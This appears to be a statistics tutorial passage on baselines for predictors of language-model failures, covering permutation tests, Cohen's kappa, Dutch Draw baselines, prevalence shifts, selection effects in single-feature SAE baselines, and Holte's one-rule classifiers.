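Shuffling fixed predictions is suitable when the predictor was finished before it was run on the test data. A probe trained and tested on the same data set by cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, needs a different procedure. scikit-learn's `permutation_test_score` shuffles the outcomes and retrains the classifier from scratch for each shuffle, so the null distribution includes any score that the training procedure can get from meaningless labels. A test with 1,000 shuffles therefore needs 1,000 extra rounds of training.

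The function implements one of the two tests in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010). The other test shuffles each feature's values separately among inputs with the same outcome. This preserves how each feature relates to the outcome but breaks the relationships between features, so the test can show whether a classifier uses features in combination. It isn't useful for a rule based on a single feature, because the shuffling wouldn't change the rule's numbers of hits and false alarms.

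### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa builds the rate-matched guess into the score. Statisticians designed it to measure agreement between two people who sort the same items into categories, and here the two "raters" are the predictor and the model's actual behaviour. In the definition that van de Bijl and colleagues use,

kappa = (accuracy − expected accuracy) / (1 − expected accuracy),

where the expected accuracy is that of a rate-matched guess, qr + (1 − q)(1 − r). Kappa is 1 for perfect forecasts, and a random guess has an expected kappa of 0 at any flag rate. For feature 17,491,

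kappa = (0.927 − 0.708) / (1 − 0.708) = 0.75.

The feature thus covers about three quarters of the distance from a rate-matched guess to perfect accuracy. The same calculation with F1 gives the same answer, (0.792 − 0.173) / (1 − 0.173) = 0.75. At a fixed flag rate, both metrics are linear in the number of hits, so the correction removes their differences in scale and offset. A researcher who reports kappa therefore doesn't have to choose between the feature's accuracy of 0.927 and its F1 of 0.792.

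A poor flag rate still limits how high kappa can go. With 45 flags for 61 failures, at least 16 failures go unflagged, so kappa would be only 0.82 even if all 45 flags were correct. Kappa also needs to be reported with a p-value, because on a small data set a random guess can have a kappa well above zero by chance.

### Where the prevalence comes from

The value of q for a prevalence-matched guess can come from three places. One is the prevalence in the test data, which makes the expected F1 equal to q and is the right choice for a reference line beside a test score. This choice slightly favors the baseline by giving it one number that the real predictor may not have had, since nobody knows the exact number of failures before running the model.

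Someone could run this baseline in advance by using the prevalence in the training data. If the test data has a different prevalence, the guess flags too many or too few inputs, and its expected F1 on the test data is 2qr / (q + r), where q is the test prevalence and r is the training prevalence. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated the audit's prompts with five different random seeds, and the model's accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%. The 300 prompts in the running example are from the run with the most failures. Someone who estimated q from the other four runs, where about 16% of prompts failed, would flag too few prompts and have an expected F1 of 0.18 instead of 0.20.

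That gap is harmless, but it can be much larger when researchers balance their training data. Suppose someone trains a probe on equal numbers of failures and successes, then tests it on the audit's 300 prompts. A random baseline that takes its rate from the training data now guesses each class with equal probability and has an expected F1 of 0.289, but the researcher may still call it prevalence-matched in the table.

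An operator who wants to know how useful a predictor would be in practice needs a baseline computed at the deployment prevalence. The predictor's score must also be an estimate for deployment, because a baseline at one prevalence is not comparable with a score at another. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that using their feature as a live monitor would require choosing its threshold on the actual deployment workload, and that their reported scores would be the wrong reference for a workload without the audit's unusual concentration of failures.

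### What the standard software does

Many researchers get their random baseline from scikit-learn. According to the documentation for its *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*, the "stratified" setting draws each forecast independently, at the class rates in the outcomes used to fit it. This is the independent draw, with q usually taken from the training data. The name can mislead because in other parts of the library "stratified" means that each split of the data keeps the same class proportions, whereas here the number of flags varies.

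With two classes, the "uniform" setting predicts each with equal probability, and "constant" can serve as the always-positive baseline. The default, "prior", always predicts the most common class, so when failures are the minority it gives the always-negative baseline and an F1 of zero.

The stratified forecasts also change from run to run unless the user fixes the random seed. A fixed seed makes the result reproducible, but the result may still be atypical. In the audit, one seed could produce a baseline F1 of 0.11 and another 0.30, so reporting either as "the random baseline" would misstate the comparison by about 0.1. Reporting the expected value from the formula, or the average and standard deviation of many draws, avoids this problem.

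A tutorial shows how a simulation can mislead even with some repetition. Machine Learning Mastery's *What Is the Naive Classifier for Each Imbalanced Classification Metric?* tests scikit-learn's dummy classifiers on 10,000 artificial examples, 1% of them positive. It splits the data into ten parts, scores each part separately, and repeats this three times, for 30 scores. The stratified guess has a mean F1 of 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.040. Always-positive also scores 0.020, and the tutorial concludes that the stratified guess approximates it.

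By the formulas, always-positive should score an F1 of 0.020 at a prevalence of 0.01, but the stratified guess should average about 0.010. Each part of the data has 1,000 examples, of which 10 are positive, and the guess flags about 10, so it averages 0.1 hits per part. Most parts have no hits and an F1 of zero, while a single hit gives an F1 of about 0.1. Over 30 scores there should be about three hits, but the observed average of 0.020 implies about six, which doubled the baseline. Six or more hits would occur by chance in roughly one run in twelve.

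### Is it redundant?

A prevalence-matched guess may seem redundant, since no random guess has a higher expected F1 than always-positive. Van de Bijl and colleagues also prove this, by differentiating the formula, and conclude that the baseline for a metric should be the best-scoring random guess, which for F1 is always-positive. They warn that a poorly chosen dummy classifier can be so easy to beat that the comparison is worthless.

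Their example is a data set of 303 heart patients, of whom 139 have the disease. Always-positive has an F1 of 0.629. When they trained five standard algorithms and tested them on a tenth of the patients, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier scored below always-positive. A prevalence-matched guess has an expected F1 of only 0.459, so a comparison with that alone might not have revealed this problem.

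If a paper has room for only one baseline F1, the objection is right and the baseline should be always-positive. But comparing F1 scores with always-positive leaves out how many prompts the predictor flagged. Someone with time to inspect 45 prompts can't use a baseline that flags 300. They want to know how many failures a random 45 would contain, which is about nine, compared with the feature's 42. Always-positive is also uninformative as a baseline for recall, because its recall is always 1.

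Always-positive also has no null distribution. Its score is the same on every run, so we can't use it to tell whether a predictor beat it by luck. Suppose six of the 30 inputs in a test set are positive. Always-positive has an F1 of 0.333, and a predictor that flags six inputs and hits three of them has an F1 of 0.5. A random choice of six inputs has at least three hits 7.5% of the time, so luck could explain that lead. Chance can also lower a score. The heart data have only about 30 patients in the test set, so the F1 of a prevalence-matched guess has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and a classifier that falls slightly short of 0.629 may have done so by chance.

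Precision is least reliable when a predictor flags few prompts, even though random guessing has an expected precision of q at every flag rate. A predictor that flags one prompt in the audit and gets it right has a precision of 1.0, far above the 0.203 of always-positive, but a random guess would also be right about one time in five. If it flags three prompts and all three are failures, its precision is still 1.0, but the probability of that happening by chance is 0.8%.

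## How the metric and the test set change the baselines

Flagging more cases at random raises expected F1 but not expected precision, so the random guess that is hardest to beat depends on the metric. The Dutch Draw, a method by Van de Bijl and colleagues, finds the flag rate at which random guessing scores best on a given metric and uses the expected score at that rate as the baseline.

### The Dutch Draw

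A Dutch Draw classifier ignores the inputs and flags a randomly chosen share r of them. With r = 0 it is the always-negative baseline, with r = 1 it is the always-positive baseline, and with r = q it is the fixed-count version of the prevalence-matched guess. Finding the best r takes three steps:

1. Write the metric in terms of the number of hits.
2. Replace the hits with their average, which is q times the number of flags.
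3. Find the flag rate that gives the highest result.

For F1, suppose the data set has P positives and the guess flags K inputs. The denominator of F1 is P + K, and the guess gets qK hits on average, so

expected F1 = 2qK / (P + K) = 2q × (1 − P / (P + K)).

The fraction P / (P + K) shrinks as K grows. Expected F1 therefore rises with every extra flag at any prevalence above zero, so it is highest when the guess flags everything. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) gave a similar proof of this result in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*.

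Flagging more prompts at random raises expected F1. Each extra random flag adds 2q to the numerator of F1 on average, where q is the proportion of prompts that are failures, and 1 to the denominator. This raises the score as long as q is more than half the current F1. In the GPT-2 small audit, a random guess with 61 flags has an expected F1 of 0.203. The next random prompt has a 0.203 probability of being a failure, which is more than half that F1 (0.102), so flagging it raises the expected score. The same is true of every later prompt, because the expected F1 of a random guess is always below 2q.

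Lipton and colleagues extend this to predictors that carry information. Suppose a predictor's probabilities are calibrated, so that events it gives a probability of 0.3 happen 30% of the time. It then maximises F1 by flagging every input whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can reach. A useless probe that gives every input the probability q therefore becomes the always-positive baseline if a researcher tunes its threshold for F1.

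The threshold that maximizes F1 also depends on the other inputs in the test set. If an input with a 0.1 probability of being positive has the highest probability in the set, the predictor should flag it. If nearly all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the predictor should not flag it.

Flagging one more example at random raises expected accuracy only when positives are in the majority, because the flag is right with probability q, the share of positives, and wrong with probability 1 − q. The best strategy for guessing is to predict the majority class every time, which gives an accuracy of q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. When q is exactly one half, every flag rate gives the same expected accuracy.

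When positives are rare, always answering "no" is very hard to beat on accuracy. Van de Bijl and colleagues tested six pretrained image models on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object categories with 50 validation images each. For any one category, always answering "no" is right 99.9% of the time. Each model was less accurate than that on between 43 and 112 categories, and on 24 categories none of the six beat it. Van de Bijl and colleagues treat these results as a warning of problems with the data or the models.

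The metric may be part of the problem. Each category has only 50 images out of 50,000, so always answering "no" makes just 50 mistakes. A model that finds 35 of the 50 images with 40 false positives makes 55 mistakes, so its accuracy is lower than that of always answering "no". But its F1 is 0.56, compared with 0.002 for the always-positive baseline.

### Ties and exceptions

On some metrics, a random guess has the same expected score whatever its flag rate r. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negatives left unflagged. A random guess has an expected recall of r and leaves an expected 1 − r of the negatives unflagged, so its expected balanced accuracy is 0.5. Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, both average zero. Expected precision is always q, the share of positives in the test set.

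A few of these ties don't hold when a predictor flags nothing or everything. Precision is undefined (0 / 0) if the predictor flags nothing, and the Matthews coefficient is undefined in both cases.

Van de Bijl and colleagues also report metrics on which neither extreme is best, such as the geometric mean of recall and the share of negatives left unflagged. Flagging everything or nothing makes one of the two zero, which gives the worst possible score. The best flag rate is in between and depends on the prevalence. With one positive among 50 inputs, the best random guess flags 33 and has an expected score of 0.389, compared with 0.357 for flagging half. Van de Bijl and colleagues found no general formula for this metric, so they compute the expected score at every flag rate and take the highest. They leave out the prevalence threshold metric because its denominator is zero whenever recall equals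 the false-positive rate, which happens often with random guesses.

The method considers only guesses that fix the number of flags in advance. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other way of ignoring the inputs can do better, provided that the order of the inputs doesn't affect the metric and the test set has been shuffled at random.

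Without the shuffle, a fixed list of guesses might happen to match the answers. After a random shuffle, only the number of flags affects the expected score. A separate coin flip for each input, for instance, is a mixture of Dutch Draws with different numbers of flags, so its expected score is an average of theirs and can't be higher than the best of them.

### Three guesses on six metrics

The table compares three of these guesses with feature 17,491 on the audit's 300 prompts, where q is 0.203. It includes the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better. A yes-or-no forecast counts as a probability of 1 or 0.

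| Metric | Always-positive | Always-negative | Prevalence-matched random (expected) | Feature 17,491 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | q = 0.203 | 1 − q = 0.797 | 1 − 2q(1 − q) = 0.676 | 0.927 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.838 |
| F1 | 2q / (1 + q) = 0.338 | Undefined from precision; 0 from counts | q = 0.203 | 0.792 |
| ROC AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.838 |
| PR AUC | q = 0.203 | q = 0.203 | about q | 0.706 |
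| Brier score | 1 − q = 0.797 | q = 0.203 | 2q(1 − q) = 0.324 | 0.073 |

The undefined cell depends on which formula is used for F1. If a predictor flags nothing, precision is undefined, and so is F1 when it is calculated as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Calculating F1 from counts gives zero instead, as long as the data set has at least one positive. Balanced accuracy and ROC AUC are undefined for every predictor if the data set has no positives or no negatives.

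The PR AUC of always-positive and always-negative depends on how a program handles the start of the curve, where the threshold is too high to flag any input and precision is 0 / 0. If the program sets precision to 1 there and draws a straight line to the point where every input is flagged and precision is q, the area is (1 + q) / 2. In the audit, that gives 0.60 for a predictor with no information. The table instead adds up the area in steps, which gives 0.203.

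The three guesses are weak baselines for the Brier score. A forecast that gives every input the same probability p has a Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. The score is then q(1 − q), or 0.162 in the audit. This forecast isn't a Dutch Draw, because Dutch Draws only answer yes or no.

### What a balanced test set hides

When the target event is rare, researchers often build a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. This changes both the baselines and the predictor's own score. Consider a predictor with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, which means that it wrongly flags 5% of negatives. Its F1 at prevalence q is

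F1 = 2 × 0.9q / (q + 0.9q + 0.05(1 − q)).

| Prevalence q | Precision | F1 | Always-positive F1 | Accuracy | Always-negative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.947 | 0.923 | 0.667 | 0.925 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.766 | 0.182 | 0.945 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.154 | 0.263 | 0.020 | 0.950 | 0.99 |

Every row uses the same predictor, which flags 90% of positives and 5% of negatives. With 10,000 inputs, half of them positive, it gets 4,500 hits and 250 false alarms. If only 100 of the inputs are positive, it gets 90 hits and 495 false alarms, so most of its flags are wrong.

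The predictor beats always-positive on F1 in every row, but the size of its lead depends on whether one uses the ratio or the difference. Its F1 is 1.4 times the baseline's at a prevalence of 0.5 and 13 times at 0.01, while the difference is about 0.25 in both rows. As prevalence falls, the predictor's accuracy rises slightly, but it goes from well above always-negative's to below it. Its balanced accuracy is 0.925 throughout, because recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the mix of positives and negatives.

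The true-positive and false-positive rates from a balanced test can therefore be used to calculate the scores at any other prevalence. This works only if the test positives and negatives are typical of those the predictor will be used on. It also requires an accurate false-positive rate, because at a prevalence of 0.01 there are 99 negatives for every positive, and each one could be a false positive.

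### Rules for attention features

A study of GPT-2 small shows how much these conditions matter. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a separate SAE on the output of each attention head and looked for rules that predict when its features are active, rather than when the model gives a wrong answer. They derived the rules from the model's weights. One rule predicts that a certain feature will be active at the word "then" if "If" appears earlier in the text. A feature's full description can combine many such rules, and it predicts activity if any of their patterns is present.

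They tested the descriptions on 100 features per head. For each feature, they collected the 100 text prefixes with the highest activations and 100 random prefixes on which the feature was inactive, then used half of each group for testing. An appendix instead describes 150 of each, split into thirds. Both versions leave about 50 active and 50 inactive prefixes in the test set, so the prevalence is 0.5 and the guesses would score as follows:

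| Guess | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-positive | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Prevalence-matched random (here a fair coin) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always-negative | 1, by convention | 0 | 0 |

Friedman and colleagues plot precision, recall and F1, averaged over features, against the number of patterns in a description. Because their design is balanced, flagging every prefix gives an F1 of 0.667 for every feature, so an average F1 of 0.6 would be worse than that baseline. Having the same baseline for every feature is an advantage when averaging. Lipton and colleagues point out that averaging F1 over labels of different prevalence mixes scores with very different baselines, since even a guess scores highly on a common label.

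The always-negative row has a precision of 1 because Friedman and colleagues assign that value to any description that flags nothing. Its F1 is still zero, but this convention can greatly raise precision averaged over descriptions. If 60 of 100 descriptions flag nothing and the other 40 each have a precision of 0.8, the average is 0.92.

This matters for one of the paper's comparisons, in which choosing patterns by their measured importance gave higher recall but lower precision than choosing them by the size of the weights. Some of the lower precision could come from descriptions that flagged nothing under the weight method but made forecasts under the importance method. Counting the descriptions with no flags would settle this. Pries and colleagues do the opposite and give every undefined case the worst possible score, which is zero for precision, so that a predictor can't benefit from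 an undefined score.

The balanced test is also a poor guide to how the rules would perform on ordinary text. Friedman and colleagues accepted features that were active in as few as 100 of 50,000 sequences, or 0.2%. Suppose a feature is active on 0.2% of prefixes, and its description has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%. The chance that 50 random inactive prefixes contain no false positives is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the description would probably have perfect precision in the test. On ordinary text, about 85% of the prefixes it flagged would be false positives.

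A description with no false alarms in the test could still have a false-positive rate as high as 5.8%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. With a recall of 0.9, its F1 would be 0.947 in the test, but on ordinary text it could be anywhere from that down to about 0.06.

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation favours recall over precision, because random sampling seldom finds inputs that resemble the positives but don't activate the feature. For example, one feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", unless the word "twitter" appears. A rule that looks only for "://" and "com" would wrongly flag Twitter addresses, but a sample of 50 random prefixes is unlikely to include one. Across the features they examined, between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a feature's main pattern also contained something that tends to suppress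 the feature.

Recall is uncertain too, because the positives are the strongest activations and the test doesn't show whether the rules would detect weaker ones, which are also part of the feature's behaviour. A random sample of ordinary text would contain weak activations and near misses at their natural rates, but it would have to be very large to include many positives.

### Predicting failures from the angles between concepts

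In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored their predictor at each model's own failure rate, which avoided an artificial balance between failures and successes. The predictor was meant to identify which combinations of ideas a language model would get wrong, without running the model on them. For example, a model might know who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, yet fail when asked what year the author of *1984* was born.

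Their explanation is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. In theory a model can still separate them if only a few are active at once. Lu and colleagues argue that real models do this imperfectly, and that two concepts with similar directions interfere when a question needs both. For a question that involves n directions, they define

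interference = the largest value, over directions i, of (1 / n) × Σ |cos(angle between i and j)|,

where the sum covers every other direction j. With two directions, this is 0 if they are at right angles and 0.5 if they are parallel. For the two-step questions, Lu and colleagues took the residual stream at the end of each single-step question, subtracted the average for similar prompts, and calculated the interference between the results. They kept only questions for which the model had answered both steps correctly on their own. They then ranked the combined questions from most to least interference and measured the PR AUC of that ranking, with failures as the positives.

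If a predictor ranks inputs at random, the share of failures above any threshold is about q, the model's failure rate (1 − accuracy). Precision is then about q at every level of recall, so the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC) is also about q. Lu and colleagues describe this baseline as a majority-label predictor in one place and as a random ranking in another. Both have a PR AUC of q, but their F1 scores would differ.

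They tested the method on SCAN (a benchmark of artificial commands such as "jump twice"), two-step questions, and the recall of facts in ten languages. For SCAN, they trained small transformers from scratch. For the languages, they compared the English version of a fact with a set of directions typical of text in the target language, so they didn't need to translate the question. The margins in the table are the PR AUC minus the failure rate, and ranges cover the separate settings or languages.

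| Task | Model | PR AUC | Failure rate (baseline) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | Small transformers, 11 settings | 0.026 to 0.572 | 0.015 to 0.532 | 0.009 to 0.162 |
| Two-step questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.873 | 0.784 | 0.089 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo-7B | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.050 |
| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.699 | 0.603 | 0.096 |
| Facts in ten languages | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.419 to 0.769 | 0.219 to 0.710 | 0.059 to 0.200 |
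| Facts in ten languages | Llama-2-7B | 0.380 to 0.903 | 0.316 to 0.829 | 0.014 to 0.170 |
| Facts in ten languages | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.226 to 0.713 | 0.171 to 0.632 | −0.011 to 0.175 |

A random ranking's expected PR AUC equals the failure rate. The PR AUC for Llama-3.2-3B on the two-step questions was 0.873, but the model failed on 78.4% of them, so the margin over random was only 0.089. The effect is sharper across languages. For the same model, the ranking scored 0.769 in Korean, where the failure rate was 71.0%, and 0.419 in Dutch, where it was 21.9%. The margin was therefore 0.059 in Korean and 0.200 in Dutch. Of the ten languages, Korean had the highest score and the smallest margin, and Dutch had the lowest score and the largest margin.

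The margins are modest, but chance doesn't explain most of them. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the interference values among the questions, the real ranking was significantly better than the shuffled ones in all 11 SCAN settings and in 28 of the 30 combinations of language and model. The exceptions were Japanese for Llama-2-7B, with a margin of 0.014, and Chinese for Qwen2.5-14B, which was slightly below the baseline. Lu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may recall some facts in Chinese without going through an English representation.

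The result for the two-step questions also depends on subtracting the average for similar prompts. Without the subtraction, the PR AUC for Llama-3.2-3B was 0.778, just below the failure rate of 0.784. Lu and colleagues found that typical interference and accuracy both varied between groups of prompts, which hid the relationship within each group.

The two-step test pools 26 data sets, so a ranking could beat the overall failure rate just by putting questions from the harder data sets first. This may explain some of the margin over that baseline, because Llama-3.2-3B tended to be less accurate on data sets with more interference (a correlation of −0.61). But Lu and colleagues also found that interference was associated with failure within groups of similar prompts, so it probably doesn't explain all of the margin. A stricter comparison would calculate the margin separately for each data set,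 as they did for each language.

In every SCAN setting compared, interference ranked the failures better than two simpler properties of the training data: how often the concepts in a command appeared and how often they appeared together. The paper doesn't make this comparison for the larger models, because training data are often unavailable and counting concepts at that scale takes a lot of resources.

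## The single-feature baseline

The single-feature baseline flags an input when one measured quantity is above, or below, a fixed threshold. Unlike the always-positive and random baselines, it uses the input, so it may carry a lot of information about the target event. The two concept counts that Lu and colleagues compared with interference are single-feature baselines.

### Text, output or internal unit

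A single-feature baseline can use a quantity from the prompt text, the model's output or the model's internals, and each source allows a different comparison.

| Kind of feature | Examples | Access required | What a predictor shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface property of the input | Whether a certain word appears; the prompt's length; the position of a name | The text | It does more than detect that property of the prompt |
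| Property of the output | The model's confidence, such as the probability of its chosen answer | The output probabilities | Looking inside the model adds something to its visible confidence |
| One internal unit | The activation of one neuron or SAE feature | The activations | Combining several units adds something to the best single one |

A baseline that uses a surface property, such as prompt length, measures how well someone could forecast the event without running the model. The model's confidence is the baseline that matters most to an operator, who often already has it. A single internal unit tests whether a predictor's added complexity is useful, since a circuit of 26 attention heads should predict better than its best head alone. A predictor can beat one kind of feature and lose to another, so a comparison with the best neuron doesn't replace a comparison with prompt length.

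An internal unit may also just track a surface property of the text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 data sets to detect properties of text. In one data set, which mixed human writing with text from ChatGPT, a single SAE feature distinguished the two with an ROC AUC of 0.82. The feature was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a rule based only on the last character would have used the same clue.

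### Building the rule

The construction has five steps:

1. List the candidate features before looking at the outcomes. For an SAE, this includes fixing the layer and the token positions, because every alternative adds another set of candidates.
2. Split the inputs into a training set and a test set, with near-copies of a prompt on the same side.
3. On the training set, try each candidate in both directions (flagging high values or low ones) at a range of thresholds. Keep the combination with the best score.
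4. Freeze the feature, the direction and the threshold.
5. Score the frozen rule on the test set, with the same metric as the predictor under study.

The thresholds in step 3 should include one that flags every input. The chosen rule then can't score below always-positive on the training set, which avoids the collapse that gave some fitted baselines in Mi and colleagues' study an F1 of zero. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations whose true features are known, runs a fine-grained version of this search, trying 499 thresholds for each probe on part of the training data and keeping the one with the highest F1.

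When the pool of features is large, researchers often make a shortlist first. Kantamneni and colleagues took the 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted a one-feature probe to each. Ranking by raw difference can miss good candidates because it favours features with large activations. A feature whose average rises from 10 to 12 ranks above one that rises from 0 to 1, even if the second separates the classes perfectly. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation, as in the GPT-2 small audit, reduces this problem.

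### One named feature or the best of many

Suppose a researcher suspects, before seeing any results, that a model fails on prompts of more than 20 tokens. This is the only candidate rule, and its direction and threshold are already fixed, so the researcher can score it on all the data. The p-value from shuffling its flags needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

The best of 24,576 SAE features is different, because the search favours features that happen to fit the prompts it used. To see how much this matters, suppose that every feature is pure noise and flags 61 of the audit's 300 prompts at random, independently of the others. Each feature is then a prevalence-matched guess, with an average of 12.4 hits and a standard deviation of 2.81. In a normal distribution, about one value in 24,576 is more than 3.94 standard deviations above the mean, so the best feature should have about

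12.4 + 3.94 × 2.81 = 23.5 hits,

which is an F1 of 23.5 / 61, or 0.385. The exact hypergeometric distribution has a slightly longer upper tail than the normal one. It gives an average of 24.5 hits for the best feature, or an F1 of 0.40.

This is higher than the always-positive F1 of 0.338, although the feature contains no information. About 68 of the noise features would beat always-positive, which takes only 21 hits. A feature with 24 hits would have a p-value of 0.00009 if a researcher tested it as though it had been the only candidate.

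The table gives the exact averages for pools of different sizes. The last column assumes that the new data have the same prevalence and that the feature flags the same share of inputs.

| Noise features in the pool | Average F1 of the best one, on the data used to choose it | Its average F1 on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.203 |
| 100 | 0.323 | 0.203 |
| 1,000 | 0.359 | 0.203 |
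| 24,576 | 0.401 | 0.203 |

The effect grows slowly with the size of the pool, and much of it appears with only ten candidates. Trying ten properties of a prompt by hand and reporting the best one therefore inflates the score too. Correlations between real SAE features make the pool effectively smaller, but searching over thresholds and directions makes it effectively larger. Feature 17,491's F1 of 0.792 is still nearly twice what the best noise feature would score.

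### Removing the selection effect

Scoring on held-out data removes the apparent advantage of the best noise feature. If a researcher chooses that feature on half of the prompts and scores it on the other half, its expected F1 falls back to about 0.203. The drawback is that a smaller test set makes F1 noisier. The F1 of a prevalence-matched guess has a standard deviation of about 0.065 with 150 prompts, compared with 0.046 with 300.

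Cross-validation uses the data more fully, but the search must start again in every round, using only that round's training data. Splitting the data after the search doesn't help, because a noise feature with 24 hits in 300 prompts keeps those hits when the prompts are divided into five parts. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi cross-validated their classifiers on a fixed list of features, which they appear to have ranked on all 300 prompts, so their scores may include some of this effect.

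Choosing the feature on the test data inflates its score, which exaggerates the finding if the feature is the discovery, but makes a circuit or probe look worse than it is if the feature is the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against exaggerating a discovery by choosing between methods on validation data and reporting the chosen method's test score. They warn that picking the best of many SAE probes by test score could have made SAEs seem better than the alternatives.

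A permutation test can account for the search without setting any data aside, provided that it repeats the whole search after every shuffle:

```
best = highest F1 of any candidate on the real outcomes
b = 0
repeat m times:
    shuffle the outcomes among the inputs
    shuffled_best = highest F1 of any candidate on the shuffled outcomes
    if shuffled_best >= best:
        b = b + 1
p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)
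```

Shuffling leaves the table of activations unchanged, so the test preserves the correlations between features. About 88% of shuffles would produce a best feature at least as good as the noise feature with 24 hits, so its p-value would be about 0.88 instead of 0.00009. To get a p-value below 0.05, the best of 24,576 noise features would need 27 hits, an F1 of 0.443. A feature named in advance would need only 18 hits, an F1 of 0.295.

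The permutation test shows whether any feature in the pool predicts the event better than chance, but it doesn't correct the upward bias in the winning feature's F1. An unbiased estimate of that F1 requires held-out data.

### One-rule classifiers

A single feature can be surprisingly hard to beat. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested a program called 1R on 16 data sets, most of them standard in machine learning at the time. For each attribute, 1R builds a rule that predicts the most common class for each value of that attribute. It then keeps the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. 1R divides numerical attributes into intervals, so its rules can be a little more flexible than a single threshold.

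Holte compared 1R with C4, a leading program for building decision trees, which can combine many attributes. Both programs trained on a random two thirds of each data set and were tested on the rest, and Holte averaged the results over 25 random splits. On average, 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4. Most of that gap came from two data sets, on chess endgames and soybean diseases, and the average gap on the other 14 was 3.1 points.

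The table lists percent accuracy on eight of the data sets. "Best on test" is the highest test accuracy among the candidate one-attribute rules, so it shows the accuracy obtained by choosing the rule on the test data.

| Data set | Examples | Majority class | 1R | C4 | Best on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 51.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Hypothyroidism | 3,163 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 97.2 |
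| Congressional votes | 435 | 61.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.2 |
| Votes, best attribute deleted | 435 | 61.4 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 87.9 |
| Iris flowers | 150 | 33.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 | 95.9 |
| Breast cancer | 286 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
| Labour negotiations | 57 | 64.9 | 71.5 | 77.2 | 87.4 |
| Chess endgames | 3,196 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 | 69.2 |

C4 predicts the party of a member of Congress from their votes 34.2 points more accurately than the majority-class baseline does. But 1R, a rule that uses only one vote, comes within 0.4 points of C4. Comparing C4 only with the majority class would therefore suggest that combining votes helped much more than it did. In the chess data, by contrast, combining features accounts for most of C4's gain over the majority-class baseline. The simpler baselines are still needed alongside the single-feature one, since 1R scored below the majority class on breast cancer.

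The last column shows the selection effect on real data. Choosing the rule on the test data made no difference to accuracy for mushrooms or hypothyroidism, where the test sets had more than 1,000 examples. It raised accuracy by 15.9 points for labour negotiations, where the test set had about 19 examples, and the single-attribute rule then scored well above C4. Holte used these figures as an upper limit on what a better way of choosing rules could achieve, and called that limit rather optimistic.

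Holte proposed one-rule accuracy as a benchmark in place of the majority class, and argued that a more complex rule should be accurate enough to justify its added complexity. This benchmark made sense because much of the variation in published scores reflected how easy each data set was. Excluding the chess data, the accuracy of the best one-attribute rule had a correlation of 0.99 with the median accuracy that earlier studies had reported on the same data. Holte acknowledged that some practical problems, such as predicting protein structure, do not have simple solutions.

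Features can predict well together even when the single-feature baseline scores poorly. *The development of Holte's 1R Classifier* (Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten, 1995) extends 1R because learning programs often dismiss an attribute that matters only in combination with others. Suppose a model fails whenever exactly one of two features is active, and each feature is active half the time, independently of the other. Knowing either feature alone leaves the chance of failure at 50%, but the two together predict every failure.

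### Probes with one neuron

Interpretability researchers have also used single-feature rules to find where a model represents a property. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe is a single-feature rule. They tested for more than 100 properties of text, such as being in French, in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and scored the probes mainly by F1 on held-out data.

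Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that scored very well, including some that were active almost only on French text, code written in Go, or patent documents. Other high scores were misleading. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in ordinary text. The rest were on section headings, which are too rare to appear often in a random sample of negatives.

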